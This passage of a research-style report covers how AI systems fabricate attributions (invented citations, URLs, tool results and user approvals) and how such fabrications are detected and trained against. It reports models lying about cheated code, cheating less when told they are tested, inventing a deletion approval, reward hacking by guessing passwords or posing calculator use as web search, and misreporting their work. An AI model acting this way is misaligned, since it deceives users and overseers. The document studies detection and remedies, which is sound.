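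Behaviour can also provide evidence without access to activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's account of them was so convincing that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader. The code contained different numbers from the ones the model had described, which changed what the solution did. peralice calls this lying. In one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

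False descriptions that hide cheating are what we would expect from functional deception. But the percentages measure cheating, not false descriptions, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. A better test would compare how often the model misdescribes its code when it has cheated and when it hasn't. If it misdescribes honest solutions just as often, carelessness is the better explanation.

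### Does the cause matter?

One response to this uncertainty is to judge attributions only by their effects. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* takes this approach to misinformation in general, defining it as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever caused it. A traveller who pays 550 dollars because of an invented approval loses the same money whether the agent lied or got confused. The standard is also practical, because investigators can tell from a log that the traveller never approved the fare, but not what the model believed.

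Anthropic's audit has one score for "user deception", which it defines as unprompted and intentional, and another for input hallucination, whether or not it is intentional. The judge model can identify an invented approval as input hallucination by comparing it with the user's messages, but to count it as deception, the judge must also infer an intention from the transcript. Wrong inferences can raise or lower the deception score even if the audited model invents approvals just as often.

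The objection is that the right remedy depends on the cause. Shao relies on this too, arguing that remedies such as fact-checking often assume a communicator with intentions and so are inadequate for systems that have none. Agrawal and colleagues similarly distinguish invented references from falsehoods that repeat misconceptions in the training text, such as the idea that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Better training text might reduce the repeated misconceptions, but it is less clear that it would stop a model inventing references, since those were never in the text.

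The September findings also seem to weaken Shao's premise that AI systems have no beliefs or intent. If a model registers that its test runs are invented, something in it distinguishes them from real results, even if "belief" is too strong a word for it.

The effect is enough to decide whether a report needs correcting or the traveller should get a refund, but a developer can't tell from it what to change. The new wording of Claude Code's notifications should help an agent that would otherwise mistake a notification for the user's reply. It would have done little in the code-review case, where Fable 5.1 wasn't confused about consent. The permission check that stopped the model didn't depend on what it believed.

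## How can a fabricated attribution be detected?

To detect a fabricated attribution, a checker matches a report against a record. The procedure has the same four steps for every kind of party:

1. Extract each attribution from the report, noting the party, the content, the occasion, and whether it is a quotation or a paraphrase.
2. Find the record of what that party produced on that occasion.
3. Test whether the content is in the record.
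4. Test whether the report kept its meaning.

Suppose the travel agent writes, "The airline has announced a sale, and you told me 550 dollars would be fine." The sentence contains two attributions, so the checker needs both the airline's website and the log of the user's messages. If the website has no announcement, the checker should also search the other records. Finding the claim in a forum post would show that the attribution was transferred rather than invented. The fourth step catches distortions, such as a rumour reported as a confirmation.

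Much of the difficulty is in the second step. When a checker finds no record, either the party produced nothing or the checker searched in the wrong place.

### Looking up references

The simplest way to check a reference is to compare its title with those in a bibliographic database. The software described in *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) counts the single-character changes needed to turn the cited title into a catalogued one, and accepts the reference if the two titles are at least 90 percent similar. This allows for typing errors but does not check the authors' names.

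*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a fuller check that looks up the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, or searches by title if there is none, and then tests the authors, title, year and venue separately. When the open model Qwen2.5-32B supplied five references at a time, 45.8 percent of the titles were correct but only 16.0 percent of the author fields were. Checking only titles could therefore accept many references that credit the wrong people.

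A reference that matches nothing may still be real. In the large study by Zhao and colleagues, the first search left 4.9 percent of references unmatched, and further cleaning reduced this to 1.54 percent. *Testing Our Foundations* found no title match for 239 of 904 candidate references, but called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and the reference contained provably false details.

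Automatic tools are less reliable. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the bad ones. Such errors often come from badly extracted PDF text and gaps in the databases.

### Web addresses that never existed

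Chatbots often cite a web address instead of a full reference. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether such addresses exist. They took about 23,000 addresses that ten commercial systems had given in answer to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and the other eight were models with a search tool. The check worked as follows:

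1. A program extracted each address and requested the page.
2. It counted the address as dead if the request failed. It made an exception for "access forbidden" errors, which publishers often send to automated visitors.
3. It looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.
4. It classified the address as stale if the archive had ever saved a copy, and as hallucinated if not.

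| Systems | Addresses | Dead | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 4.8–5.2% | 3.0–3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Two Gemini models with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 0.8–1.1% | 4.6–4.8% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 0% | 5.4–8.8% |
| Gemini's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

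Together, the deep research agents hallucinated 10.7 percent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 percent for the other systems. But that average mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which gave about 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with search, so it isn't clear that deep research itself makes the problem worse.

Stale addresses probably came from a real but outdated search index. None of the dead addresses from the four OpenAI models with search were stale, which suggests that the models generated them instead of retrieving them. Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this.

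In a second test, three newer models gave 168,021 web addresses when answering experts' questions from 32 fields. About 8.2 percent of the addresses were dead, and the rate ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied most across fields, from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in medicine. These figures include addresses that once worked.

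Rao and colleagues treat their hallucination rates as lower bounds, mainly because they left out ambiguous errors. But the rates could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated. All the systems they tested are now old.

The researchers also turned the check into a tool, urlhealth, which models could use to test and replace their own citations. On 435 of the experts' questions, the share of dead addresses in final answers fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate breakdown of all the addresses the models proposed, 0.4 to 1.8 percent were probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of the addresses in its final answers were not live.

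The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses from their earlier data in a real browser, 89 percent led to a working page or to a working site that blocked access.

Confirming that an address works completes only the second step of the procedure. The experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, and a model that has to supply a live link could pass the tool's check with any page on the right subject.

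### How many flags are right?

Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms when fabrications are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 references, 30 are invented, and a checker catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. About 19 of its 48 flags would then be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 28.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Real | 19.4 | 950.6 | 970 |
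| Total | 47.9 | 952.1 | 1,000 |

The checker raises about 48 flags, and about 60 percent of them are right. In general, if a share *p* of references is invented, and the checker flags a share *d* of the invented ones and a share *f* of the real ones, the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If only 0.39 percent of references were invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, only about 16 percent of the same checker's flags would be right.

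Real checkers tend to do worse than this imaginary one. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve language models and a simple DOI lookup on real references and 14 kinds of faulty ones. The DOI lookup wrongly flagged the fewest real references, 4.3 percent, but caught only 21.8 percent of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged the most, 70.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the best balances, catching 90.6 percent of the faulty references and wrongly flagging 15.4 percent of the real ones. At those rates, it would flag about 177 of the 1,000 references in the illustration, about 27 of them correctly.

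With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references but still wrongly flagged nearly half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, although no database is complete. Models are also more likely to wrongly flag real papers that are newer than their training data. Without database access, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of the real references in the main test and 75.9 percent of those from 2024 and 2025.

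Kim and colleagues got much better results by running a rule-based program first and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model with tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this method caught 99.0 percent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the real ones. They regard this as a best case because they developed the program alongside the test. In the illustration, more than half of its flags would still be wrong. Checking only the flagged references instead of all 1,000 would nevertheless save a great deal of work, provided nobody treats a flag as a verdict on the author.

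### Quotations and paraphrases

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same words, but its designer has to choose which differences it ignores. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes models that wrote education plans with quotations from parents. The researchers' check ignored differences in spacing and character encoding. All 17 quotations that human experts chose passed, compared with 95.0 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's, 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's and 40.6 percent of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's. When the check also ignored punctuation, the rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini both rose to 59.4 percent. The test covered only ten interviews, and the prompt hadn't explicitly asked for exact quotations.

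A simple search also rejects quotations that join separate passages. In *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, a model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. The researchers therefore searched for each piece separately and rejected a quotation only if a piece was missing.

A string search can confirm that quoted words appear in a source, but it can miss distortions. If an airline's policy reads "Tickets are refundable only if we cancel the flight", a search will find the words "Tickets are refundable", even though quoting them alone changes the meaning. Someone still has to compare the meaning of the quotation with that of the full passage.

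That comparison is a support check, which tests whether a cited passage supports the claim attached to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, combined it with a string search. They had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. GPT-5.4 supplied genuine quotations about as often, and they fully supported 75.6 percent.

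Most of the shortfall came from claims that included a detail missing from the quotation. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation recommended aspirin without saying when to start. Another model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read and found full support for some of the remaining claims, which raised the total to 85.1 percent. Opus 5 had credited the guideline correctly in those cases but chosen a poor quotation, so checking only the quotations would overcount fabricated attributions.

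The judge in this study was a language model. Its agreement with two human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.858 and 0.810, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The annotators also co-wrote the study, and they labelled only 70 cases.

Models that check citations do worse when the wrong passage is on the right subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers replaced the cited page of a court decision with another page from the same case. In the basic test, eleven models caught between 36.5 and 60.6 percent of the swaps. GPT-4o, which caught the most, also wrongly flagged 34.9 percent of the correct citations. The models often accepted a page because it concerned the same dispute, without checking whether it stated the point it was cited for.

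### Tool logs and user messages

An agent's report about a tool is easier to check, because the harness can log every call and result. Gurram wrote a program that tests, without a language model, whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, whether any changes it made were correct, and whether the values in its answer came from the right results. If an agent reports 31 degrees in Mumbai, some tool result for Mumbai has to contain or imply that number.

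The program disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. The simulated tools' correct outputs supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. In eight of them, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators accepted it. The annotators saw a description of each task instead of the correct output. They also agreed closely with one another, so agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right.

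Reports about longer jobs contain statements that no simple rule can match to a log. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 real reports with the conversations and tool records behind them and found a false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24 percent). This figure is not a rate of fabricated attribution, because a false claim such as "the fix works" doesn't attribute anything to anyone. In a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong, 69.3 percent overstated success, as that example does.

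Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim and compare it with the records, guided by a list of common kinds of error. It scored 93.06 percent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers gave it the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, so telling it what to look for seems to help a good deal.

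A log is useful only if the agent can't write to it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that intercepts each call and records it in a directory the agent can't change. Comparing this log with the agent's account reveals calls the agent fabricated or left out. Comparing the calls' arguments also reveals distortions. For example, one agent reported searching in Montreal but had sent a request for Ashburn.

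Even the log can be misleading if a tool's output misdescribes what the tool did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) concerns the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. Suppose a fare program checks only one airline but returns "No fares under 500 dollars". An agent that repeats this is quoting the tool accurately, and a checker that compares its statement with the same text will find no error. Only inspecting the program's code would reveal the problem.

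For statements about a user, the checker needs the messages the user really sent. The user role alone doesn't identify them, because harnesses also put other material there. A string search of the real messages would have exposed the made-up approval "Bypass limit for deletes please" before the model deleted anything. If an approval is paraphrased, the checker has to judge whether the real messages support it, and the harness should probably ask the user again if the result is doubtful.

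### Automated audits

Developers also use models to look for failures they haven't specified in advance. One model sets up situations for the model under test, and another judges the transcripts. The results depend heavily on how the first model searches.

Two such tools, Petri and SURF, produced different results when researchers used them to test the same Claude models against Anthropic's published principles. Petri runs conversations of up to 30 turns, often with simulated tools, while SURF searches for single prompts that reliably trigger a failure. In the SURF tests, fabricated claims made up 72 percent of Sonnet 4.6's 106 confirmed violations and 75 percent of Opus 4.6's 88. Fabrication was not a main problem in the Petri tests, which confirmed only seven violations by Opus 4.6, four of which were denials that it was an AI.

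SURF's percentages are shares of the violations it found, not of the models' replies. It also concentrates on whatever is easiest to trigger, so a low count from this one auditing tool is weak evidence that a model rarely fabricates. Many of the fabrications it found were ordinary false statements, such as invented coefficients with no source, but in one case Opus 4.5 presented made-up cell counts as data from a study, although the user had supplied no data. Reading a model's internal activations can add evidence about what it registered, but whether the attribution is true still has to be checked against the record.

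### Which agent introduced the error?

When several agents pass a claim along, a checker can compare each message with the one before it to find where the false attribution first appears. Researchers have studied a broader version of this problem, called "failure attribution", where "attribution" means assigning responsibility for a failed task.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target of failure attribution as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method picks that step, and agent accuracy is how often it picks the right agent. Who&When, a common test described in *FALAT* (2026), contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and step. Methods find the right agent much more often than the right step, according to *Error-Propagation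 Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

One failed run can contain several linked errors. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) identified which kinds of error tend to lead to which others, and gave a judge model this information to help it look for later errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score for naming the right kinds of error rose from 33.5 to 42.1 percent on one set of runs. Accuracy at naming both the kind and the exact place rose only from 13.7 to 15.3 percent, and on a set of long coding runs it was 2.0 percent.

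These methods may not suit fabricated attribution well. They start from failed tasks, so they would miss a run in which the agent invented a search result that happened to be correct. They may also identify a different step as the source of the error. In the shared memory example, the false statement about the airline first appears in the last message, but the cause might be the earlier summary that dropped the forum post. Someone repairing the system would want to know about both steps.

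### What cannot be checked

Some attributions cannot be checked against a record. The tapes in the *Masson* case could not prove that Masson had never said the disputed words, because Malcolm said some of their conversations were untaped. When an AI system reports an unrecorded phone call, a checker likewise can only ask the participants what they remember.

A record may also exist but be inaccessible. Rao and colleagues cite a test of miscitations in which a checker was nearly perfect when it could read the source, but its accuracy fell to 66–80 percent when the source was behind a paywall. Companies also delete logs, and harnesses replace old messages with summaries. Of the 395 disputed claims Yang and colleagues collected, 56 remained unresolved because the surviving records didn't establish the state of the work. Even a complete log may not be trustworthy, because few of the systems Wang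 and colleagues surveyed report any protection against tampering, such as signed tool records.

Even a complete record of what someone said may not settle whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning. The main judge used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with one alternative model at a kappa of 0.788 and with another at only 0.647, although all three had the same claims and quotations. When competent judges disagree about a paraphrase, a checker should be able to answer "unresolved" and show the original words beside it.

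## Can training make models attribute truthfully?

A developer can use a checker to train a model as well as to catch its mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The model should learn to name real sources if the grader can distinguish them from made-up ones, but otherwise the same process can teach it to fabricate sources.

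### How grading rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, and all three were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge body of text and has no pattern to help it with a fact that appears only once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 was most accurate on highly cited papers.

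Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training often fails to do this, because developers optimise models for tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The incentive remains even when a model can search the web, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search finds nothing.

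Human ratings can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident.

Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule, which the test should state in its instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

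*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only if the model is more confident than the threshold.

Suppose a model is 40 percent sure that a reference is real, and *t* is 0.75. The penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give it as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

| Grading | Expected score for giving the reference | Score for "I don't know" |
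|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.4 | 0 |
| With the penalty | 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 | 0 |

A model that follows this rule gives fewer references, but a larger share of them are real. Suppose it could offer 100 references, with 90 percent confidence in half of them and 40 percent in the rest. If its confidence is accurate, listing all 100 includes about 35 invented ones. Listing only the first 50 reduces that to about 5, but also leaves out about 20 real references. The improvement comes only from withholding the weakest guesses, since the model's knowledge of the literature is unchanged.

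OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. On short factual questions, without web access, the small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and apparently declined the rest. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. Right-or-wrong grading puts o4-mini slightly ahead. With a threshold of 0.75, where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the small GPT-5 model would average −0.56 points per question and o4-mini −2.01. The full-size GPT-5 model improved much less, answering 40 percent incorrectly against 46 percent for o3.

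The rule can't stop a model that is confidently wrong, as GPT-4 seemed to be when it repeatedly credited an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman. It is also poorly suited to approvals, because an agent can search the transcript to see whether a user approved a deletion and doesn't need to estimate the chance. All-or-nothing grading might still encourage invented approvals. If a grader gives a point for completing the deletion and nothing for stopping to ask, an agent that makes up the approval will score higher than one that asks.

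### The calculator and the login screen

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then acted as if it had searched for the answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If the model tells the user that it looked the answer up, it credits the web with an answer that no page supplied. The tool log would contain a browser call, so to catch this a checker would have to read what the call did.

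Williams and colleagues describe the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developer intended. They don't say which reward was at fault. A reward for any use of the browser could have been enough to cause it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) labels the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model may have benefited from not having to cite anything. The two explanations need different fixes, and it isn't clear from the published evidence which is right.

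The behaviour was rare but persisted in later models. Williams and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. They had also tried to forecast the GPT-5.4 rate by having the model write the next reply in old conversations, but this predicted only 1.7 per 100,000, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real product. A developer could therefore train this behaviour into a model and see little sign of it in tests.

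Anthropic has described a clearer case of a faulty reward. Some computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training began at a login screen, but the model had no password. An honest agent would report that it couldn't log in, but the training rewarded guessing common passwords or finding a way around the screen. Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens, and every Claude model it tried looked for credentials every time. Because these included earlier models, the test doesn't isolate the effect of these rewards.

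Rewarding an agent for appearing to finish a task that it can't finish honestly could teach it to invent a missing tool result, just as it could teach it to guess a password, though only the invented result is a fabricated attribution. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments either encouraged such shortcuts or allowed them, and it removed those environments from future training until it could fix them.

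### Rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI used impossible tasks for the opposite purpose when it trained GPT-5. It rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks came from three settings in which earlier models had often misled users:

- coding jobs with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access
- questions that required a tool, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
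- requests with something important missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there

OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on similar problems. It counted a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | Deceptive replies, o3 | Deceptive replies, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
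| Questions about charts, with the charts removed | 87% | 9% |

A model that describes a missing chart is inventing a document's contents, so the drop from 87 to 9 percent is directly relevant to fabricated attribution. The model made fewer attributions, but in this test no attribution to the chart could have been true.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides this training, so the table doesn't show how much the training contributed. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. A model could do well on all three by giving up too easily, as it could with the status line that Sethi and colleagues tested. A developer can discourage this by including tasks that the model can complete and penalising it for claiming that it can't.

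Evidence from ordinary use is less dramatic, but it also suggests that GPT-5 deceives less often than o3. A monitor that read the models' private reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of o3's replies and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. OpenAI estimated that 81 percent of the monitor's flags were right and that it caught 84 percent of deceptive replies. GPT-5 did worse only in leaving out citations that its instructions required. In many of those cases it had no relevant source, so leaving out the citation was better than citing something irrelevant.

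Later models didn't keep improving on every measure. Williams and colleagues tracked a category called "Lying About Tools", which covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. Its rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4 (about one reply in 480). Over the same period, false claims to be working in the background fell from 16.0 to 8.3. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with training, because rates for a single model also varied from week to week and OpenAI changed its system prompts. The sample excludes conversations with file attachments and all traffic from coding agents, where false reports about tools may be more common.

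### Rewards for supported claims

Another approach uses a support check as the reward. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to answer questions from a set of passages. It earned a higher reward the more of its sentences a checker found supported, and it learned to copy from the passages.

The table shows its results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. The researchers also tried two common defences: a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a penalty for copying.

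| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied from the passages | Average length, in words | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% |
| Support reward, penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% |
| Support reward, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% |

By the checker's measure, the support reward almost eliminated unsupported claims. But the answers shrank to about one short sentence and contained far fewer of the facts the questions asked for. Each penalty reduced copying, but the model then scored well in another way, by declining more questions or writing empty sentences such as "The song was released."

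A copied sentence isn't a fabricated attribution if the model credits it to the right source, and readers want direct quotations to be copied. But a model can earn the reward by copying, without learning to paraphrase accurately. Before training, the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were 3.7 times as likely to be unsupported as the ones it copied.

Pham and colleagues therefore designed a reward that gives credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

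1. Less than half of its words belong to runs of five or more words copied from the passages.
2. The checker doesn't accept it on the basis of the question alone, which rules out empty sentences.
3. The checker finds that the passages support it.

Training then compares each sentence with all the others in eight answers to the same question. Standard training scores whole answers, so a copied sentence gets credit for the good sentences around it.

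The researchers trained four small models this way and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. In the median case, the share of self-written sentences that the passages didn't support fell by 38 percent. The number of supported ones per answer rose by 46 percent, so the models were not just making fewer claims. A different model from the reward's checker judged the errors, which makes it less likely that the trained models had only learned to score well with the checker. Human annotators also found that the share of unsupported sentences in one model's answers fell from 33.2 percent before training to 24.8 percent after.

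Models trained with the new reward declined fewer questions. They answered some that they should have declined because the passages didn't contain the answer. A developer who used this reward alone might undo some of what a model had learned from impossible tasks.

Other researchers have tried to stop models from earning a reward by saying less. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that combines accuracy with the number of supported claims and the relevance of the answer, so a very short reply doesn't automatically score highest.

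### Does the named source support the claim?

Pham and colleagues' reward is based on whether all the passages together support each sentence, so citing the wrong passage would not lower the model's score. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, uses a reward based on individual citations. One part is the share of cited identifiers that match an entry in the retrieved text, so invented identifiers lower the score. For the other part, a judge model compares each claim with the text it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

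This design also deals with a model that stops citing. An uncited claim scores 0 if the judge decides it needed a citation. A model could still avoid the penalty by writing claims too bland to need a source, like the empty sentences in the experiment by Pham and colleagues. The judge can also be wrong, and training would then favour whatever weak evidence the judge tends to accept.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids a judge by using citations that people have already made. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the work cited in a passage from a published paper. The model has five actions to search and read, and must choose a paper it has retrieved. The reward depends only on that final choice.

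A model under these rules can't invent a paper, but it can still pick the wrong one, which would be a transferred attribution. The published citation is also an imperfect standard, because an author may have cited a weak source and the model would get no reward for finding a better one. If the reward gives no credit for declining to choose, the argument by Kalai and colleagues also applies, and the model maximizes its reward by always guessing.

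### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, train a model to disclose its failings in a report separate from its answer.

A confession doesn't remove a fabricated attribution. If the travel agent tells the traveller that the search found a seat at 462 dollars and confesses elsewhere that the search found nothing, the traveller is still misled unless someone reads the confession or the harness acts on it. Confessions may still improve the model's incentives. If the developer grades the answer and the confession separately, the model can earn a reward for honesty without giving up the reward for a convincing answer.

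Whoever grades a confession would still need the tool log. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by admitting something minor, such as a clumsy summary, and leaving out the invented fare.

### False reports during training

Anthropic has measured how often its models misreport their own work during training. An automated classifier compared the model's final account of each task with what it had done, and flagged clear contradictions. In environments that all the models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46 percent for Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison. Newer models ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 percent, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18 percent.

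The decline is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training made the models more honest. Anthropic also reports rates over each model's full training, where the mix of tasks differs between models. A mix with fewer impossible tasks would produce fewer false reports even if the model hadn't changed. Comparing models in shared environments removes much of that problem but not all of it, because each model also learned from other tasks, and a stronger model has fewer failures to misreport.

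The classifier is also deliberately strict, so it probably misses subtle misstatements. If newer models misreport their work more subtly, the measured rate could fall even if they are no more honest. Only some of the flagged reports would be fabricated attributions, as with the work reports that Yang and colleagues checked.

peralice tentatively judged that Fable 5.2, the newer model that misdescribed its own code, lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, although Fable 5.2 cheated far less often on most of the tasks. A training reward based only on the final message could make the lying and overclaiming worse, because it would favour the most convincing descriptions whether or not they matched the code.

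## How can agents carry proof of who said what?

Suppose the travel agent hands the Lisbon purchase to a separate booking agent with the message "The traveller approved 550 dollars." The booking agent has never spoken to the traveller and can't read the travel agent's transcript, so before it pays, it has to decide whether to believe the travel agent.

Developers can attach a note of where a claim came from, sign the message, or attach records that the sending agent couldn't have written. Notes and signatures help against careless relays and impostors, but they don't expose a sender that made up an approval.

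### What the common protocols record

Agents often communicate through two open protocols. Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different developers send each other work.

In MCP, each response has the same ID as the request it answers, so a harness can match a result to the call that produced it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also advises developers to make errors in their own software, such as timeouts, distinguishable from errors sent by the other side. Otherwise, an agent might report that the airline's server had refused a request it never received.

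The programs at each end of a Model Context Protocol connection can state their names and version numbers, but the protocol doesn't verify them. According to Model Context Protocol, developers shouldn't rely on these names for security decisions, and an agent must treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of an A2A message, which include an ID, a role, the content, and optional references to a task or conversation. The role is "user" for any message from the program that requests the work and "agent" for any reply. The travel agent's message to the booking agent would have the user role, although no person wrote it. No field is reserved for who first made a claim or the evidence for it. A developer could put that information in the optional metadata, where the sender can write anything.

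The booking agent can't inspect how the other agent produced the message either. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so neither agent can access the other's tools or memory.

### Notes on where a claim came from

Summaries and memory software tend to drop a claim's source, so one remedy is to store the source in a separate field. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents, all running on small open models. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one but received nothing to verify the claim with.

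In the baseline, agents passed on only text. In the other version, each agent received and returned a structured record that listed the claim, whether anything supported it, its source, the evidence, and how it had been passed along.

| After five stages | Same model throughout | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with the same meaning, text only | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Claims with the same meaning, with the record | 97.0% | 95.7% |
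| Unsupported additions as a share of the output, text only | 31.1% | 59.0% |
| Unsupported additions as a share of the output, with the record | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The format may explain part of this improvement, because the record gave the claim its own field, which made it easy to copy. The first three models in the mixed chain changed the claims so little that they probably copied them. Copying is a good way to relay a claim, but the experiment can't show whether knowing the source made the models more careful. Cao and Dou leave the effect of each part of the record to future work.

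They also measured how often the record itself survived. An output counted as preserving it only if it passed five checks:

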